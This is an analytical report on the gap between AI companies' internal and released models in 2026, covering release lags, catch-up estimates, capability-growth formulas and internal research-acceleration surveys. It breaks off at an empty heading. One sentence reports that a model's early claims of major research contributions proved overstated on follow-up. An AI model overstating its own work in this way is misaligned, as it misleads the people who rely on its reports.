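Some of the clearest signs of unreleased models in the autumn of 2026 came from mathematics. On 8 September, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI credited a "next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI later called it "one of our internal models". In November, Anthropic followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude.

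These results are strong evidence of when a model existed. A model that has produced a proof must have existed before the announcement, and finding and writing up a proof of this kind presumably takes at least some days. OpenAI therefore very likely had something better than Astra on the day it launched Astra. Outsiders can also check a proof without access to the model that found it, which is not true of a score on a private benchmark.

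The proofs are much weaker evidence of how large the capability gap is. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents at once for Navier–Stokes, and outsiders don't know how far Astra would have got with the same number of agents, computing budget and human help. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be due to a larger effort rather than a better model. There is also a dispute about how OpenAI reached its result and who deserves the credit. Companies announce the problems their models solve, not the ones they fail at, so a few spectacular successes are weak evidence of average performance.

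Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field. Models are easier to train by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, so an internal model could be far ahead in mathematics and only slightly ahead in office work. The best test would be to give the public and internal models the same unsolved problems under the same conditions, and to publish the failures too.

### The case that lags are short

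Buck and Anders believe companies have mostly stopped keeping models secret for long periods, as they did from 2022 to 2024. They think companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them because competition is much stronger. OpenAI had a large lead when it launched ChatGPT, but it probably can no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months without losing ground to competitors. They wrote this before Anthropic publicly released a Mythos-class model. They call Mythos Preview a partial exception, since outsiders at least saw test results about a month after its internal deployment.

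The essay's best-known number, 2.5 months, is a rough guide to how far insiders are ahead in general, so it can't be used as an estimate of how long models stay unreleased. Buck imagined learning more either by taking a job at a leading AI company or from a crystal ball that reveals everything he would otherwise know $n$ months later. He asked what $n$ would make the two equally useful for helping AI go well, and his median guess was 2.5. Company employees he asked gave similar answers. The figure covers safety methods and the trustworthiness of colleagues as well as model capabilities, and Buck considers the safety information more important. His starting point is also unusual, because he hears a lot of gossip from people inside the companies.

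Most of the dated cases from 2026 fit a short lag. Astra's was probably a matter of weeks, and METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 predate the public version by 47 days. For Mythos Preview, 105 days passed between its first internal use and the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class. GPT-4's seven-month lag is far outside this range, but it isn't quite comparable because it starts at the end of pretraining, whereas Astra's earliest date falls during reinforcement learning, a later stage. Measured the way Buck and Anders measured GPT-4, Astra's lag would be longer than 45 days, possibly much longer.

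### The case that lags are growing

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models. He argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not help a company build the next one. The company has to build filters against misuse, design a user interface, arrange secure deployment with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that are of little use for AI research, such as designing slides. Patel adds that if each release seems to threaten another group of jobs, companies may fear that new models will provoke the public or the government, while internal research attracts less attention.

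Meanwhile, he argues, the benefits of release fall, because a company that expects to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will care less about revenue from its current models than about getting there first. Astra is some evidence that exclusive use is valuable. Sottiaux wrote that it was probably OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had made his team so productive that they brought some of their plans forward by six months.

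But OpenAI gave up that advantage within weeks. A company also needs revenue and confident investors to pay for the computing power behind its next model, so one that stopped releasing products could run short of money and fall behind. Patel's argument works best for a company with a secure lead, plenty of funding and AI that greatly speeds up its own research. Buck and Anders agree with him about such a company. They expect lags to shrink in the near term, but think lags could grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead. The main disagreement is therefore about how soon a company will feel safe enough to hold back its models, which can't be settled by looking at past releases.

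Employees' accounts suggest that safety concerns may start to lengthen release delays before incentives do. Mills based the 24 November Axios report on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

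The number of sources makes it very likely that the debate is real. The report is much less useful as a measurement, because it gives no test score or date for "far more powerful". Employees who think a model is too dangerous to release also have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues who find it unremarkable. Still, Amodei's announcement six days later confirmed part of the story, since Anthropic did pause general releases.

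Patel thinks a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor. Amodei had suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it this way. Under his rule, a company could still keep a model internal indefinitely, but it could not use that model to develop a better one.

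In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The sample is small, and the interviews recorded expectations rather than measuring how long models stay unreleased. But they took place months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, so the answers were not a reaction to that decision.

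### Epoch AI's catch-up method

Epoch AI estimates how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Because the open and closed models are separate models, there is no release date to measure to. Epoch AI instead measures how long it takes before an open model is about as capable as an earlier closed one. The same approach could work for a model like Model 2, which may never be released but which public models will eventually match.

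The calculation goes day by day. For each day $t$, it takes the open model with the highest ECI score so far and looks back through the record of the best models of any kind. It finds the latest day $s$ on which the best model was not significantly better than today's best open one. The lag on that day is

$$L(t) = t - s$$

and the final estimate is the average over all days in the period.

A simplified example uses four of Epoch AI's scores. The open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November and GPT-5.2 reached 153.7 on 11 December. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so by these scores alone, 17 November was the last day when no closed model was better than Kimi K2.6. That gives a lag of 154 days.

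The scores are uncertain, though, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and treats the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 passed that test against Gemini 3 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.2, the relevant day would move to 10 December and the lag would fall to 131 days.

By this method, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average difference in capability was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI warns that it may be understating the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and partly because companies with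 closed models do not always release their best ones. The second reason is the release lag itself, so open models trail the true frontier by roughly four months plus however long the best closed models stay unreleased.

Applying the method to internal models would mean replacing the open models with the public frontier and the closed models with the best internal ones. That would require a dated list of internal snapshots from every leading company, because the true frontier is the best model at any of them. Each snapshot would need scores on benchmarks that had also been run on public models, with similar tools, settings and safeguards. The list would also have to include models that the companies never intended to release, because the method handles those cases best.

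Anthropic's AECI comes closest, but it covers the unreleased models of only one company.

Even with all the data, the 5% rule could hide a small gap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 extended about 3 points on either side. If two models had independent errors of that size, the weaker one would come out ahead in only about 0.2% of samples if their true scores differed by 8 points, but in about 30% if they differed by 1.5 points, like Model 2 and Mythos 5. In the second case, the method would count the weaker model as having caught up and report a lag of zero. Testing both models on the same tasks would help, because some of the errors would cancel out. A study of internal models should still publish the result with and without the 5% rule.

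### The lags compared

The 2026 cases suggest a working range of about six weeks to three and a half months for how long companies hold models before releasing them. This range is more likely to be too short than too long, because several of the start dates are only the earliest that outsiders can establish. It excludes models that a company holds back indefinitely, which a forecast should treat as a separate possibility.

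| Model | Start date used | End date used | Lag | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Informal account |
| o1 | Q* in existence, November 2023 | General release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Informal account |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | Release of the older or newer version, 2024 | 2 to 9 months | Developer's statement, vague about dates |
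| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days | Dated public record |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Developer documents |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in training, 20 July 2026 | Launch, 3 September 2026 | 45 days | Developer documents |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal activities under way, 7 August 2026 | Launch, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Developer documents |
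| Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations, 23 September 2026 | General release of Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days | Dated outside test |
| Model 2 | In existence by 15 July 2026 | None planned | Open-ended | Developer document |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Announcement of the proof, 8 September 2026 | None known | Open-ended | Developer's statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Reportedly dropped or delayed, September 2026 | Unknown | Press reports |

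## Converting a release lag into a capability gap

The 2026 cases suggest that companies usually hold a model for six weeks to three and a half months before releasing it. The resulting capability gap depends on how fast AI is improving and on whether the delay is getting longer or shorter.

### Steady growth and a fixed lag

Let $C(t)$ be the true frontier on day $t$, on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line. ECI points already behave this way. Time horizons grow by doubling, so they need a logarithmic scale on which each doubling counts as one step. Let $g$ be the growth rate on that scale and $L$ the release lag. If companies release every frontier model unchanged after $L$ days, the best public model today is the one that was the best internal model $L$ days ago. The public frontier $P(t)$ is then

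$$P(t) = C(t-L)$$

With a constant growth rate, the true frontier has risen by $g$ times $L$ since that day, so the level bias is

$$C(t) - P(t) = gL$$

The public curve has the same slope as the true one, so there is no slope bias.

If time horizons double every $D$ days, a release lag of $L$ days is a gap of $L/D$ doublings, so the best internal model's horizon is $2^{L/D}$ times the best public model's. With a doubling time of 105 days and a lag of 90 days, the factor is about 1.8. If the best public model had a 10-hour horizon, the best internal model's would be about 18 hours.

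The 105-day doubling time comes from *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post about METR's enlarged task set. The post puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, between a four-month trend for models from 2024 and 2025 and a three-month trend for 2025 alone. Fits over longer periods give slower growth. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports fitted doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over all years. Epoch AI puts the current rate for the ECI at 14 points a year.

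| Release lag | Horizon factor, doubling in 188 days | Doubling in 129 days | Doubling in 105 days | Doubling in 52.5 days | ECI points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 180 days | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 300 days | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 53 | 11.5 |

If progress becomes twice as fast, as in the 52.5-day column, a 90-day lag means a 3.3-fold gap instead of a 1.8-fold one. Buck and Anders similarly argue that two months of company insiders' information could be worth far more once AI is improving faster.

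The ECI column agrees best with the 129-day column, because at Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days. For a 90-day lag, using a doubling time of 105 days instead of 129 only raises the factor from 1.6 to 1.8.

The growth rate also has to come from the subject in which the gap is being estimated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Applying a growth rate from coding to a subject with slower progress would exaggerate the gap in that subject.

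Open-weight models offer a rough test of the formula, because outsiders can measure both their lag and their gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the formula gives only 4.7 points for a four-month lag. But the four-month figure counts slightly weaker open models as having caught up. Without that allowance, the lag is six months and the formula gives 7 points. Closed models also improved faster than the trend that winter. The record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in late April, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lag would equal 9 points. The formula therefore works reasonably well if the lag and the gap use the same definition of catching up.

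### A changing lag

If the lag varies, $L$ becomes $L(t)$, the lag of the model that sets the public frontier on day $t$. The slope of the public curve is then

$$P'(t) = g(t-L)\,\big(1-L'(t)\big)$$

Here $g(t-L)$ is the true growth rate $L$ days ago, and $L'$ is the rate at which the lag changes, in days of lag per day. The slope bias is the difference between this and the true growth rate today:

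$$P'(t) - C'(t) = g(t-L)\,\big(1-L'(t)\big) - g(t)$$

With constant growth, this simplifies to $-gL'$.

Suppose the lag grows from two months to five over a year. Then $L'$ is 3/12, or 0.25, and the public curve rises at three quarters of the true rate. A true doubling time of 105 days looks like 140 days. Over that year, the best internal model's horizon grows about 11-fold, while the best public model's grows about 6-fold.

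A shrinking lag has the opposite effect. If it falls from five months to two over a year, the public curve rises at 1.25 times the true rate and the doubling time appears to be 84 days. This extra growth is temporary, because a lag cannot fall below zero.

Part of the measured acceleration since 2024 could therefore come from companies releasing models sooner. As an extreme case, suppose the lag fell from ten months, the informal figure for o1 in September 2024, to two months in September 2026. That is a drop of eight months over 24, so $L'$ is about −0.33 and the public curve would have risen at 1.33 times the true rate. The true growth rate would then be about 10.5 ECI points a year instead of 14. That is still much faster than the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, so shorter lags probably don't explain most of the acceleration.

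A changing lag also affects the conversion table, because the table's doubling times come almost entirely from public models. If the public doubling time is 105 days and the lag grows by a quarter of a day per day ($L' = 0.25$), the true doubling time is about 79 days. A 90-day lag then means a capability gap of 2.2 times, rather than the 1.8 times implied by the public doubling time. Anyone who expects lags to grow can correct for this by dividing the public growth rate by $1-L'$ before estimating the gap.

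### Late signs of acceleration

If AI progress suddenly speeds up inside companies, the public curve keeps its old slope for another $L$ days while the gap grows. With a 90-day lag and a doubling time that falls from 105 days to 52.5, the gap grows from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 3.3 over those 90 days. After that, the public curve's slope matches the internal one again, and the gap stays at its new size.

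Outsiders then need time to recognise the change. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, and fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities, with the data determining where the lines met. If every model accelerated and the scores were moderately noisy, the method found the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated, which is more realistic if one company speeds up first.

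The simulation measures the detection delay from when the acceleration appears in the models in the data, so a release lag adds to that delay. With a 90-day lag, outsiders would detect the change five to six months after it started. After 180 days at the faster rate, the best internal model's horizon would be about 11 times as long as at the start, compared with 3.3 times under the old trend.

The method also produces many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On real data, it placed a change in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, slightly below the researchers' threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold would detect real accelerations sooner but produce more false alarms. An apparent acceleration in public scores is therefore weak evidence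 by itself, but a good reason to look for other evidence, such as dated results from internal models.

### Changes to the model before release

The basic formula assumes that the public gets the same model that staff used. If safeguards or other changes lower the released model's score by $r$, the public frontier is $C(t-L) - r$ and the gap becomes

$$C(t) - P(t) = gL + r$$

A constant $r$ widens the gap but doesn't change the slope. At 14 points a year, each ECI point removed at release widens the gap as much as 26 more days of lag. If companies tighten their safeguards over time, $r$ grows and the public curve rises too slowly, and the reverse happens if they loosen them.

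No one has published a value of $r$ for a whole index. A single value for all subjects would be misleading because safeguards lower scores much more in some subjects than in others.

Companies also improve models between first internal use and release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and this makes $r$ negative. Measuring the lag from first internal use would overstate the gap if we assumed that the first internal version was as strong as the released one. The best starting date is the day staff first had a version about as capable as the public one. For many models that date is later than first internal use, so the lags in the previous section may be somewhat too long for this calculation.

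### Steps in the frontier and models that stay internal

The true and public frontiers both rise in steps, because each is a running maximum that stays at the highest score so far until a better model appears.

Suppose one company produces a better model every two months and releases each after one month. At 14 ECI points a year, each model improves on the last by about 2.3 points. The gap is 2.3 points for the first month after a new model appears internally, then zero for the second month, when the public has the same model. The average is about 1.2 points, which matches the formula's result for a one-month lag. The formula therefore estimates an average, and the gap on a particular day can be much larger or zero.

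Suppose the company never releases one of these models. The public frontier then stays flat for four months instead of two. In the last of those months, the company already has the next model, and the gap reaches 4.7 points. When the company releases that model, the public frontier jumps two steps and the gap disappears. One unreleased model can therefore pause the public frontier without changing its long-run trend.

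If the company stops releasing models altogether, the lag of the best public model grows by one day each day. $L'$ is then 1, the public slope stays at zero, and the gap grows by 14 ECI points a year.

The frequency of releases can also distort the trend. Suppose a chart carries the best score forward until the next record. If a company releases a model every four months, its latest model is on average two months old. If it switches to smaller releases every two months, the average age falls to one month, and the public record gains about a month of progress without the company improving its models any faster. To avoid this, Epoch AI's report on acceleration also fitted its curves to data that joined successive records with straight lines, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

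### Several developers

One company's delay affects the public frontier only when no rival has released a model as strong. Suppose company A has the best models, and rival B reaches each level $d$ months after A. If A releases after $L_A$ months and B after $L_B$, the lag of the public frontier is the smaller of two numbers:

$$L_{\text{public}} = \min(L_A,\; d + L_B)$$

If A never releases anything, and B is two months behind A and releases after a month and a half, the public frontier trails A by three and a half months, or about 4 ECI points. Without a rival, the gap would grow indefinitely.

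Mythos Preview is a possible example. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners on 7 April 2026, when the best public ECI score was 158.6. If the April version was about as strong as Claude Fable 5, which later scored 162.5, the gap that day would have been about 4 points. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later, on 23 April, and its score of 161.7 would have narrowed the gap to less than a point, although the public had to wait until June for Fable 5. These figures are rough because Fable 5 may have been stronger than the April model, or its safeguards may have lowered its score.

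OpenAI's releases mattered more at that time. If the company had kept its models internal, the best public score at the end of April would have been 155.9, from Claude Opus 4.7. That is 5.8 points below the actual best public score, or five months of progress at the usual rate.

The median time a model spends at the top of the index can make rival companies look closer than they are, because a company can replace its own model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's September data, however, OpenAI held the record from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 with four successive models.

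Rival models may also be close overall but further apart in one subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. If OpenAI had kept Astra internal, the public frontier would have been 2 points lower overall but unchanged in software engineering.

Competition does not help if every leading company delays for the same reason, such as a new law or a shared concern about misuse. Withholding can also slow rivals. Buck and Anders think developers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rivals cannot distill a model they have no access to, so $d$ may grow when the leader stops releasing models.

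### Comparing the gap with measurement error

A capability gap can be real and still be too small to see in the scores. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose this was the best public model and the true frontier was 90 days ahead, with a doubling time of 105 days. The frontier's horizon would then be about 1.8 times as long. Scaling the estimate and its interval by that factor gives about 8 hours 43 minutes, with an interval from 3 hours 17 minutes to 37 hours, which overlaps most of the public model's interval.

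The corrected estimate is well inside the original interval. At this growth rate, a lag of about 219 days would move the estimate to the upper end. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Going from 3.5 to 6.5 hours takes about 94 days of progress, roughly as long as the lag in this example.

Opus 4.5 was already near the limit of METR's tasks, which widened its interval. For earlier models, the error was usually about a factor of two in each direction, or 105 days of progress. Most release lags from 2026 would fall within that margin. ECI scores are somewhat more precise. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends 3.3 points above its score, or about 85 days of progress. A six-week lag, worth 1.6 points, is smaller than that, and a lag of three and a half months, worth 4.1 points, is slightly larger.

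Choices in the analysis can also hide or cancel out a gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks count. At a 105-day doubling time, that drop equals 78 days of progress. It comes almost entirely from excluding a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

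Other choices usually lower the horizons of recent models too. Reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower them by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human task times might lower them by another 30% or so, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The longest time estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, and the strongest models get much of their credit from the tasks with those estimates. A correction for unreleased models raises the horizon, so it can nearly cancel these reductions. For example, a 90-day lag multiplies the horizon by 1.8 and a 40% reduction multiplies it by 0.6, for a combined factor of about 1.1.

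Correcting for the lag is still worthwhile, because measurement error is partly random, while a lag always makes the public frontier look too weak. Knowing the lag more precisely would help much less. Lags between six weeks and three and a half months correspond to factors from 1.3 to 2.0, a much narrower range than Opus 4.5's interval. If the two uncertainties are independent, combining them widens that interval by only a few percent.

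Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of the shared error, so paired tests like METR's of Anthropic's public and internal models can detect smaller gaps. Adding more public models to a trend makes the estimate more precise, but if every model came out 90 days after its first internal use, the trend would still lag internal capabilities by 90 days.

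## Using developers' reports of internal results

Developers can test a model as soon as it works, so their own figures are the most direct evidence of how far released models lag behind the best unreleased ones. But developers choose the tests, the settings and how to describe the results, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the work. An internal result therefore needs adjusting before it can correct a series of public results, and the adjustment can be large, as it was for OpenAI's o3.

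### o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

The two scores differ in several ways. OpenAI got its 25% with aggressive settings for test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a question. Its December chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. OpenAI also changed the model before releasing it, and a staff member said the released o3 was faster and better suited to everyday use. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a separate reasoning test, also scored the released version lower. It measured the December version at 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing, and the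 released version at 53% on a medium setting.

The problems had probably changed too. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. The change in problems cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, the December system would still have scored 45 out of 290, or almost 16%, even if it solved none of the 110 new ones. At least a third of the drop must come from something else, most likely a difference in the computing or the model.

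OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and could see most of its problems. It had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

The December figure could still be accurate. If OpenAI had a system that could solve a quarter of the problems at great expense, that system was part of the true frontier. But its score isn't directly comparable to those of public models tested at ordinary settings. In the ECI's formula, the difference between 10% and 25% equals about 5 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 14 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, a forecaster who relied on the December figure alone would have placed the ordinary o3 roughly four months to a year too far ahead. That error is larger than most of the release lags from 2026.

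### Anthropic's slope ratios

A single benchmark is a weak basis for a correction, so Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, looks more promising. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) uses it to compare the company's recent rate of improvement with its earlier one. Anthropic took each model's best configuration, dropped models that did not advance its own frontier, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. Anthropic repeated the fit with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

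The range is wide because the later line can cover a very short period. For example, if the earlier trend was 12 points a year and the later line covered only the 61 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, staying on trend would add 2 points. If Mythos Preview scored one point higher than that, the later slope would be 18 points a year and the ratio would be 1.5. If the later line covered a whole year, the same extra point would raise the ratio only to 1.08. Mythos Preview's score had large error bars, so the highest ratios may reflect little more than one uncertain score.

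To test the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models and found that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic remained most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. The false alarms in the simulations by Ho and colleagues are another reason for caution, because Anthropic's method is similar to theirs.

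Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, and the main dispute is about the cause. Anthropic argued that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from AI. It also pointed out that the slope reflects help from earlier models, since nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute. When staff followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admitted that they are also the part it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive.

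Whether people or AI found an improvement hardly matters for estimating today's true frontier, because the model is equally capable either way. It matters more for forecasting, because a one-off human discovery might raise the trend once, while AI that speeds up research could keep raising it.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that newer unreleased models made a lasting change, rather than a one-off jump, look more plausible to METR, though a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may exaggerate the increase. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's models falls to 1.4 when the fit includes all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

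The frontier is the best model at any company, so applying Anthropic's ratio to a public index could easily overestimate the frontier's progress. Multiplying Epoch AI's 14 points a year by 1.9 would also count some of the acceleration twice, because the 14 is an average since September 2024 and already includes the faster months. The slower period in the ratio was itself fast by older standards, since most of it came after the April 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's public index. A slope ratio is hard to use without the dates of both periods.

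### From faster researchers to faster models

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is the geometric mean of answers that varied widely. By October, the average estimate for the most capable internal model was about 12 times. Brinsa reports that the October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

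Even an accurate survey would measure the wrong thing for a capability trend. Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, and part of AI progress comes simply from training on more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a simple model of this. It treats labour and computing for experiments as equally important to research, so a speed-up of $u$ in labour speeds up research by only $\sqrt{u}$. If a share $c$ of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, which does not speed up, overall progress accelerates by

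$$a = c + (1-c)\sqrt{u}$$

With $c$ at one half, a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a ninefold speed-up. With $c$ at one third, doubling the pace requires a speed-up of about 6. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The figure of 12 from the Slack polls is surprisingly close, and she takes the match as some support for the view that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace.

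Anthropic's assumptions in April were much less favourable. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. In the same formula with $c$ at one half, that corresponds to replacing the square root with a power of about 0.3. A 12-fold speed-up would then make progress about 1.55 times as fast, whereas Cotra's square root gives 2.2 before any allowance for harder ideas. Because the result depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well, staff surveys are too weak to set the growth rate in a correction. They can still show the direction of change if the company asks the same people the same question each time.

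Anthropic's other survey is even harder to use. Of the 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so the milestone cannot be plotted on a chart.

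According to the same report, OpenAI was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that this figure measures how long the agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they achieve. An agent that spends a night on a dead end raises the figure as much as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably be slower than its metrics for agent use and coding.

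The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, is more useful because it includes success rates. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The simplified version of METR's formula sets the odds of success equal to the time horizon divided by the task length. If we treat these as three-hour tasks, the success rates imply horizons of about 2.6 hours in October and 0.9 hours in March. That is a doubling about every 140 days, close to the public trend since 2023.

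OpenAI's figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's agents were not necessarily much weaker. METR bases its figures on how long tasks take people new to a project, while OpenAI's are presumably based on its own researchers, who would finish the same work sooner. The tasks also differ, and the standards for success may too. Only the growth rates can reasonably be compared, and even that comparison could be misleading if staff gave the agents harder work as the agents improved.

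The mix of tasks can also change the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If OpenAI's agents did only these two kinds of work, an average of 46% would mean 39% of the tasks were checks. Raising that share to 60% would lift the average to 57% without any improvement in the models. A useful series would report each kind of task separately or keep the mix fixed.

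The November report also has a section on an "OpenAI ECI", so at least two companies now keep their own versions of Epoch AI's index. Scores from the two versions would be comparable only if both covered enough of the same tests and the same released models.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article by Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

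A steady index is evidence against adding an acceleration to every company's curve, but a level correction may still be needed, because an internal index can rise steadily while staying months ahead of the public one. The report also shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its products. The two companies therefore gave similar accounts of their code but quite different accounts of their speed.

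Google DeepMind's position may be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its most senior leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Outsiders would need dated scores from the index to tell whether this progress came after October or whether he was describing something that the index does not capture.

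### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

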